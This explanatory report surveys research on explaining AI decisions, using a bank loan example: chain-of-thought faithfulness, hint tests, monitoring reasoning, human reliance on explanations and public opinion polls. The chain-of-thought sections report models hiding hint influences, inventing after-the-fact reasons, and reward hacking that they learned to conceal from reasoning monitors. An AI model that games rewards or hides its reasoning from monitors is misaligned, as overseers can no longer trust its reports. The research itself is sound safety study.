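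Of these methods, this one comes closest to being legible to the public, because it produces ordinary sentences. It is harder to judge whether those sentences are true. The descriptions sometimes mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, and a reader can catch those errors by checking the text. A reader cannot catch a false statement about the model's reasoning this way, and a good reconstruction does not prove that every sentence in the description is true. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

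## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Most current language models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. People can read these steps without a tool for interpreting the model's activations. If someone asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, the model might write that it needs the third side, work out that this is 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm. Anyone who remembers some school geometry can check these steps.

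Suppose the bank used a language model to assess Alice's application, and the model wrote that her debts were high for her income and that she had missed a payment in March. She could understand this without help, and she could tell the bank if she had never missed a payment. Attribution shares and lists of features are much harder for her to use. A chain of thought therefore looks like the easiest kind of explanation for the public to understand.

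One practical problem is that Alice might never see the model's chain of thought. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, left the leading proprietary models out of their comparison because the companies' interfaces supply only summaries of the reasoning. The more serious problem is that a chain of thought can be easy to read and still be unfaithful.

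### Why the text and the computation can differ

A chain of thought is part of the computation, because the model produces each token from all the text before it, including its own earlier steps. Readers also take it as a description of the computation, but it can help the model reach an answer without accurately describing how the model got there. The model runs many of the calculations behind each token in parallel. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a single sequence of sentences can capture at most one of these parallel routes to an answer.

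Researchers who traced the circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the remark that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps that ended in 4, but analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the remark and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit.

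Training does little to ensure that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. As Roytburg and colleagues point out, developers train reasoning models largely on whether the final answer is correct. A step that helps reach the right answer earns the same reward whether or not it describes what the model did.

### Planting a hint

The usual way to catch an unfaithful chain of thought is the hint test. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. The researcher then asks the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint presumably made the difference, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The result is the fraction

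(answers that switched to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint) ÷ (all answers that switched to the hinted option)

Cases in which the model kept its original answer do not count, because there was no influence to acknowledge.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These were only two models, both now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with public parameters. The hints changed 10,276 answers across 498 questions, and the models acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were almost unrelated to model size. The kind of hint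 also mattered a good deal.

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint only reordered the options, and changed too few answers to compare.)

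Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure for nominally the same model. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model, so the higher rate doesn't show that models have become much more faithful since 2025. A third study, cited by Barez and colleagues, found 59% for DeepSeek-R1 but only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, so such training does seem to help.

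The same transcripts can give different rates depending on how they are classified. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Another method, which first searched for keywords related to the hint and accepted any match, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because models usually mentioned the professor but then argued for the answer on other grounds.

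The test can also understate or overstate a model's faithfulness. It understates it when an answer would have switched to the hinted option anyway, and may overstate it when a model mentions every hint but leaves out influences that nobody planted. The test works because the researcher already knows what the model ought to mention, which is not the case with an ordinary question.

Using a rough keyword count, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers, the part most users read. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the answers. A user who receives only the answer and a justification may therefore miss an influence that is plain in the chain of thought.

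Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer is not a reliable way to find out. The words in a chain of thought can clearly affect the answer, as Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by planting sentences there as though the model had written them. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They inserted a line telling the model to leave him out, with either a plausible reason or an absurd one about hating humans. With the absurd reason, the share of lists containing the expected name fell from over 99% to 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and to about 8% for two Qwen models.

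The researchers then asked each model why it had left the name out. The models gave the planted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was absurd, and in 14% to 71% when it was plausible. Otherwise they gave an unrelated reason, such as that Einstein overshadowed other scientists. No model would normally write the absurd sentences, so the lowest rates probably exaggerate the problem. Still, if Alice asked a chatbot why it had refused her, it would write a new explanation, which could differ from the reasoning that led to the refusal.

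### Which steps change the answer?

A chain of thought may run to hundreds of steps, and a reader naturally wants to know which of them mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this without planting anything. They stopped the model just before a step, had it finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is

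(share of reruns reaching the answer from after the step) − (share reaching it from before the step)

In one chain of thought for a competition geometry problem, two remarks were so similar that a reader could not tell from the wording which one affected the model's chance of reaching the final answer. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which did not change the chance. It later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to discover a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

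Steps like the later one are rare. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had moved the chance by more than ten percentage points. In the smallest model they studied, with extended thinking switched off, about 2% of steps were consequential.

They then asked other language models to judge from the text alone which steps were consequential. Even a perfect judge could not reach the maximum score, because 50 reruns give only an estimate of a step's importance. The researchers therefore estimated a realistic ceiling by using half the reruns to predict the results of the other half. The best judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling on one set of problems and a sixth on another.

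Training judges specifically for this task helped, but mostly on problems the model got wrong. On those, the trained judges reached roughly half the ceiling, compared with only 10% to 20% on correct solutions. Some of the success on wrong answers may take little skill, because a wrong answer often appears abruptly in the last step and a judge can do well by flagging last steps. Correct solutions are more interesting because their consequential steps are where the model works out how to solve the problem.

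The evidence is narrow. The tests used only math problems, and the models that wrote the reasoning were small, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Most of them ran with thinking mode off. Current frontier models could behave differently. The judges were also language models, and a mathematician might have done better.

A score of zero is also easy to misread, like the zero share for Alice's income. If the model would work out the same intermediate result on every rerun, writing it down does not change the chance of success, even though the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues seem to overlook this when they describe some problems as effectively solved before the response begins. They base this on the 61% of the small model's responses, with thinking mode on, in which the chance of a right answer was already high at the first step. But the reruns include all the reasoning still to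 come, so the high chance may only show that the model could reliably work the problem out.

### What happens when training penalises the text

Developers can use chains of thought to catch misbehavior, even if they are imperfect explanations. Models in training sometimes learn reward hacking, where they get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests and does nothing else. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a second language model read the reasoning of a model like OpenAI's o3-mini. This caught reward hacking far more effectively than monitoring the first model's actions and outputs alone, and it worked even when the second model was weaker than the first.

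A model that is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions a hack can avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by not mentioning the hack. When Baker and colleagues made the monitor part of the reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they kept hacking.

Google has since seen this happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts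 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end of the run as at the start.

This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

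Anthropic has made the same mistake in models it did release. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The error had gone unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood suggests a simple check for such errors, altering only the chain of thought in a sample of episodes to see whether the reward changes.

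It is unclear how much harm these accidents did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but he does not think the accidents are the main cause. He suspects that models do not sharply separate their reasoning from their answers, so training that makes the answers look good also changes the reasoning. If he is right, this training could make the chain of thought less informative even if the company never penalized the chain of thought itself.

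There are other signs that reasoning is becoming harder to use. Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models part of a stronger model's chain of thought and tested whether they could finish the problem. Among 12 open models, there was a modest tendency for the more accurate ones to write reasoning that helped the weak models less. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and second to last for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for usefulness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Britain's AI Security Institute also found in pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

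### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model without separate checks. It must identify all the important causes of the answer and describe correctly how they fit together, though it need not report every calculation. They worry that other researchers skip the checks. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025, 21.7% relied on it as a true account of the model's computation, so their methods or safety arguments would fail if it was unfaithful. The share was 40% among the medical papers, but there were only 35 of them. The overall figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from extracts, and deciding what a paper's argument depends on takes some judgement.

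The main reply is that faithfulness depends on the task. A model can add two small numbers without writing anything, so whatever it writes about the sum may play no part in reaching the answer. To plan a long attack or solve an olympiad problem, it has to write down intermediate results and use them, and a monitor can read what it writes. Du and colleagues' results fit this view. Responses to the hardest problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to easy ones often had none.

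Barez and colleagues accept much of this, but they point out that a model can need the text without needing its meaning. In some experiments, models solved more problems when researchers let them produce a row of dots before answering, evidently because the extra tokens let the models do more computation. A longer chain of thought can therefore improve an answer without explaining it. The words also matter, however, since Hao and colleagues changed answers by changing them.

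The two sides also partly have different uses in mind. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods, while conceding that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. A monitor that catches most dangerous plans is well worth having. But Alice needs the true reason in one particular case, and she can't tell from a method's being right most of the time whether it is right about her.

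The reply also helps least in cases like Alice's. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 stories about everyday conflicts and asked whether the author of each was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the chains of thought contained a consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of the chains did. The outcome was usually close to certain before the model wrote any reasons. Judging a loan from a short list of facts is probably more like judging these stories than solving an olympiad problem. Before giving Alice the model's written reasons, the bank could at least delete the missed payment from her file, run the application again, and see whether the model still refuses her.

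## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Even a faithful explanation may not improve its reader's decisions. Suppose a loan officer at Alice's bank sees the model's recommendation to refuse her a loan and the reasons for it. The reasons might help the officer notice that the model has counted the same debt twice, or they might sound so sensible that the officer stops checking. Researchers have tried to find out which is more likely by giving people explanations and counting the mistakes they make.

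### How the experiments work

In experiments on this question, participants judge cases for which the researchers know the right answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake or whether a student passed a course. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three set-ups, in which a person decides alone, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. If people in the third set-up do better than people working alone, the whole gain may come from the prediction. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers need a group that sees only the prediction, but many experiments lack one. Of the results pooled in the meta-analysis, 33 came from comparing explanations with working alone, and only 11 from comparing them with the prediction alone.

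Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested the same 27 people in all three set-ups. Each person chose the missing panel of a visual puzzle alone, could change the answer after seeing the AI's, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and was about the same, 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, changed little after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation raised confidence without improving accuracy, so measuring confidence alone would have made it look successful.

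Researchers measure accuracy, reliance and trust. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Reliance is how often people follow the AI, whether its advice is right or wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call it overreliance when someone accepts a wrong prediction and underreliance when someone rejects a correct one. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and warn against treating trust as a measure of reliance, because people may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

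### More reliance without more accuracy

Suppose the loan officer judges 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. The model is right about 70 of them and wrong about 30. In one version of the experiment, the officer sees only the model's recommendations, and in another, the officer also sees explanations.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice (out of 70) | 56 | 62 |
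| Followed wrong advice (out of 30) | 12 | 18 |
| Followed the model in total | 68 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 56 + 18 = 74 | 62 + 12 = 74 |

With explanations, the officer follows the model 12 more times. Six of these are correct recommendations that the officer would otherwise have rejected, and six are mistakes that the officer would otherwise have caught. The gains and losses cancel out. For a choice between two options, the general rule is

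accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

where *a* is the share of cases the model gets right, *r* is the share of correct advice that the officer follows, and *w* is the share of wrong advice that the officer follows. Explanations that help the officer tell good advice from bad would widen the gap between *r* and *w*. In this example, the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 29.

The result also depends on how accurate the model is. If it were right 90% of the time and the officer's behaviour changed in the same way, accuracy would rise from 78% to about 84%, even though the officer had become worse at telling good advice from bad. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, including an explanation they haven't understood. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this doubt about earlier experiments in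 which explanations seemed to help.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a pattern close to the one in the table. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with advice from GPT-4 that was right in 80% of cases. Adding written reasons to the advice made people more likely to follow it when it was wrong and less likely to reject it when it was correct, and had no significant effect on accuracy. People also spent longer on each case, about ten to twelve seconds with reasons compared with six or seven with the advice alone.

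The tutors did slightly worse overall than the online participants (71% against 75%) because they more often overruled correct advice. But advice counted as correct if it matched the verdict of a small panel of experts, two of whom had disagreed on some cases, so a tutor who overruled the AI may sometimes have had a defensible view.

The study also shows why measuring overreliance requires a comparison group without AI. On the cases that the AI got wrong, tutors who saw its advice without an explanation gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time, but tutors without any advice got 52% of these cases wrong. The seemingly severe overreliance may therefore be mostly due to the difficulty of the cases.

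### Persuasive reasons from a language model

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether fluent written explanations help people make decisions, and whether the explanations' persuasiveness matters. Of the 320 people they recruited online, half judged whether students had passed a course, from facts such as study time and absences, and half judged whether people in American census data from the 1990s earned more than a certain amount. In each half, 40 people saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and three other groups of 40 also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. After six practice cases, each person judged 20 test cases and learned after every decision whether it was right. GPT-4o's predictions were right for roughly two thirds of the students and three quarters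 of the people in the census data.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (*p* = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that persuasive explanations would lower it. If explanations had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large 44% of the time. The experiment could still have missed a small effect in either direction.

Explanations changed how often people followed the model (*p* = 0.03). People relied on it significantly more when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The evidence for an increase was weaker with somewhat persuasive explanations, and reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

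The researchers then looked separately at cases where GPT-4o was right and cases where it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed correct advice noticeably more often than wrong advice. People who also saw an explanation followed both kinds more often, but reliance on wrong advice rose at least as much as reliance on correct advice, so they were somewhat worse at telling the two apart. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so another experiment would need to confirm it. The same applies to their comparison of how many people were more accurate than the AI. About 30% were more accurate with the prediction alone and 31% with neutral explanations, compared with 23% and 24% with the two persuasive kinds, but this difference was not statistically significant.

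The way GPT-4o produced the explanations probably limited their usefulness. The prompts asked for a verdict first and then reasons, so the reasons played no part in reaching the verdict. The model would presumably have generated equally fluent reasons for a wrong verdict, which left readers little chance of using them to spot a mistake. Faithful explanations might be more useful, but this cannot be determined from the experiment.

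### What the pooled results show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which usually means putting them on a common scale. The standard measure here is Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

(average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ (how much individual scores vary)

If loan officers' accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points from one officer to another, a *g* of 0.5 would mean a five-point improvement.

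Schemmer and colleagues pooled nine articles in 2022. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27. Both measured how well people performed when given a prediction and an explanation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked at people working with AI, with or without explanations, in 106 experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report results from 420 papers on newer experiments with generative AI, which they had AI agents find and analyse. The table gives each pooled estimate of *g* with its 95% confidence interval.

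| Meta-analysis | Compared with a bare prediction | Compared with a person alone | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

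People clearly do better with AI than without it, but explanations seem to add very little to that improvement. An effect of 0.09 would improve the results of the loan officers above by less than one percentage point, and even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, considering, for example, whether it reported how people were assigned to groups. The estimated benefit of explanations was 0.28 in the experiments at high risk of bias and 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

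The effect varies widely around this average. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations might considerably help or harm decisions, depending on the setting. The type of explanation does not seem to account for this variation. Haag estimated effects of 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which did not differ significantly.

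The last column of the table is more discouraging, because on average a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) suggest that people add most when they are good at the task themselves. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%, presumably because people who know birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one.

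The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations and suggested that researchers give the subject less attention. However, in a 2026 analysis by the same researchers, experiments that provided explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory. It compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. The 2026 finding does not overturn Haag's result, which comes from comparing people who saw explanations with people who saw only predictions.

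### When explanations reduce overreliance

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that most experiments have tested explanations in settings where they could hardly help. People can check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and checking takes effort. If an AI answers a question about a passage and explains its answer in a paragraph, checking the paragraph takes about as much work as answering the question, so many people will skip the check. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

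"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, as in earlier studies. In hard mazes, explanations reduced it, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Overreliance therefore seems to depend on the effort of checking the AI and the reward for being right, both of which a designer or employer can change.

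Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. Some real work can be checked as easily. If an explanation points to a particular part of a product, for example, an inspector can look there. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspected pictures of electronic products for defects. Those with explanations identified defective products more precisely than those with an unexplained AI, and took no longer, at about 4.5 seconds a picture.

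Cohen and colleagues found a much larger benefit in a test of logical reasoning. They gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 answered about six in ten correctly.

| Support | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
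| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations made people more willing to accept correct answers and better at correcting wrong ones. Only the group that received them scored higher than the AI, which got 60% right, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. In a separate experiment on visual puzzles, people given language-model explanations were no more accurate than people shown only the AI's prediction, and they corrected only 16.2% of its errors. Readers can check an argument about a short passage line by line, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. This would fit the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but each group had only 20 people, and an earlier study that also used LSAT questions had found no benefit from explanations.

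People may also need feedback to learn to use explanations well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the experiments from Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions were right. People who received explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the better of person or AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they received both, the estimate was positive (0.30), though its interval included zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Marusich and colleagues' participants received feedback after every decision and still showed no measurable benefit from explanations, although 20 cases may be too few to learn from.

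Lending offers poor conditions on both counts. The officer can check the facts behind a prediction that Alice will fail to repay, but nothing in her file can confirm the prediction itself. Feedback on the loans the bank grants takes years to arrive, and the officer never finds out whether applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

### Showing how sure the model is

A model can also report its confidence in each prediction. The officer can read this in a second and, if the confidence is accurate, see which cases need a closer look. In an earlier study, from 2024, Marusich and several of her co-authors found that information about a model's uncertainty led to better decisions than the prediction alone.

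*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested whether explanations improve decisions about meals for people with diabetes. Its 108 participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of further support. After seeing the suggestion alone, participants corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers when the AI was right, but changed 94 of 203 correct answers to wrong ones when it was wrong. Accuracy then improved significantly among participants who were also shown the AI's confidence (*p* = 0.004). That group had only 18 people, and they had already considered each question twice, which may account for some of the improvement.

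Cohen and colleagues' results are less encouraging. On the visual puzzles, people were most accurate when shown probabilities (60.5%), but the advantage over other kinds of support was not statistically significant. On the LSAT, showing probabilities was no better than showing only the prediction. People may also use the numbers badly. The researchers calculated that a simple rule would have reached 69.5% on the puzzles, nine points more than people achieved with the same probabilities. The rule accepts the AI's answer when its probability is well above that of the next most likely answer, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. They calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so the rule needs a test with new participants.

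### Judging a stranger's file

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Many participants in this research are recruited online and paid a few dollars to judge strangers. Professionals might behave differently, and the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants.

Research on doctors appears more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of published studies, reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. But most of these studies compared doctors' accuracy before and after they received help from the AI, so the gain may have come from the prediction rather than the explanation. Counting positive results also doesn't show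 how large the improvements were. In one study counted as positive, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

The experiments are relevant to Alice's case if she asks a member of staff to review the bank's refusal. If reading the model's reasons makes the reviewer more inclined to agree with it, the review protects her less than the bank's description of the process suggests.

These studies are much weaker evidence of what an explanation would do for Alice herself. She knows things that no participant knows about a stranger, such as whether she really missed a payment in March, so an explanation that doesn't improve a loan officer's accuracy could still let her find the error in a minute. She also has far more at stake than a volunteer, and might check more carefully, or she might believe a fluent but false explanation and give up. The difference is clearest with counterfactuals. Haag's estimate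 of −0.02 measures whether they help people classify cases, while Alice would use one to learn that she would have got the loan if she had owed £5,000 less. To test explanations for people in her position, researchers would have to put errors into decisions about the participants themselves, and count how many they notice, challenge and get corrected.

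## What does the public know about AI, and what does it want to be told?

Alice can question the bank's refusal only if she knows that a model contributed to it and has some idea of what such models do. Surveys usually measure such knowledge by asking people how much they think they have. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) telephoned 1,397 American adults and asked how much they felt they knew about AI. Only 14% answered "a great deal", while 31% chose "a good amount", 34% "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". These figures had barely changed in a year, although AI use had grown quickly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. By February 2026, roughly one in four used chatbots every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

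People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they know. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day could honestly claim to know a good amount about AI without having heard that lenders use models to score applications. Pollsters find it hard to ask about anything more specific. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that her team avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" and often offers "not sure" as an answer. On some questions, about a fifth of people choose that option.

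### Concern about AI

There is much better evidence on how Americans feel about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random instead of letting them sign up. Letting people sign up can distort the results. In one poll that anyone could join, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, only 3% did.

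All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of each group depended on the answer options. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. In Quinnipiac's survey, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. A journalist could therefore cite a good survey to report that either 9% or 34% of Americans view AI positively.

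In 2021, when Pew Research Center first asked the question, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%, and that it has hardly changed since.

The pace of development worries people too. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed by the pollster AP-NORC in September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. A similar question in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Almost the same share, 63%, answered "too quickly", but fewer people chose the other two answers. The surveys were seven months apart, so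 the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the majority is not made up of people who had no opinion and picked an answer anyway.

Americans' views on AI are not typical of the world. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries that Gallup surveyed, though worry was high in Western countries.

Many Americans want AI controlled but don't agree on who should do it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and in the AP-NORC survey 39% trusted neither political party to handle it well. The bank can't tell from these results what to put in its letter to Alice, because someone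 who wants more regulation might want explanations, safety tests, compensation or a ban.

In a survey by Britain's AI Security Institute, 68% agreed that it should be clear whether an agent is human or artificial, for example in a customer service chat, and 16% disagreed. People were less sure whether chatbots should behave as realistically as possible, with 31% agreeing, 46% disagreeing and 23% unsure.

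### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

In one survey of 170 physicians, 88% preferred AI that could explain itself, but the question did not require them to give anything up. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) examines what people choose when they have to give something up. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each met for five days, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The organisers chose jurors to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid each of them £500. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed the issues in small groups and voted in secret.

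Participants considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding between rehabilitation and prosecution for offenders. For each use, they chose among three systems.

| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
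| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors thought mainly about lives saved and kidneys wasted. They heard that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis, and one group compared a kidney match to a winning lottery ticket, whose holder doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment, accuracy mattered less to jurors because they doubted that there was a single best person for a job, but they thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation could help an offender change, and some doubted that software could predict reoffending at all. Jurors worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine.

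The witnesses may have influenced the result. For the medical cases, they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supported stroke patients. For recruitment and justice, the jurors heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but from nobody who would be assessed by them. The two juries also differed on recruitment, with Manchester's votes divided equally among the three systems while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one.

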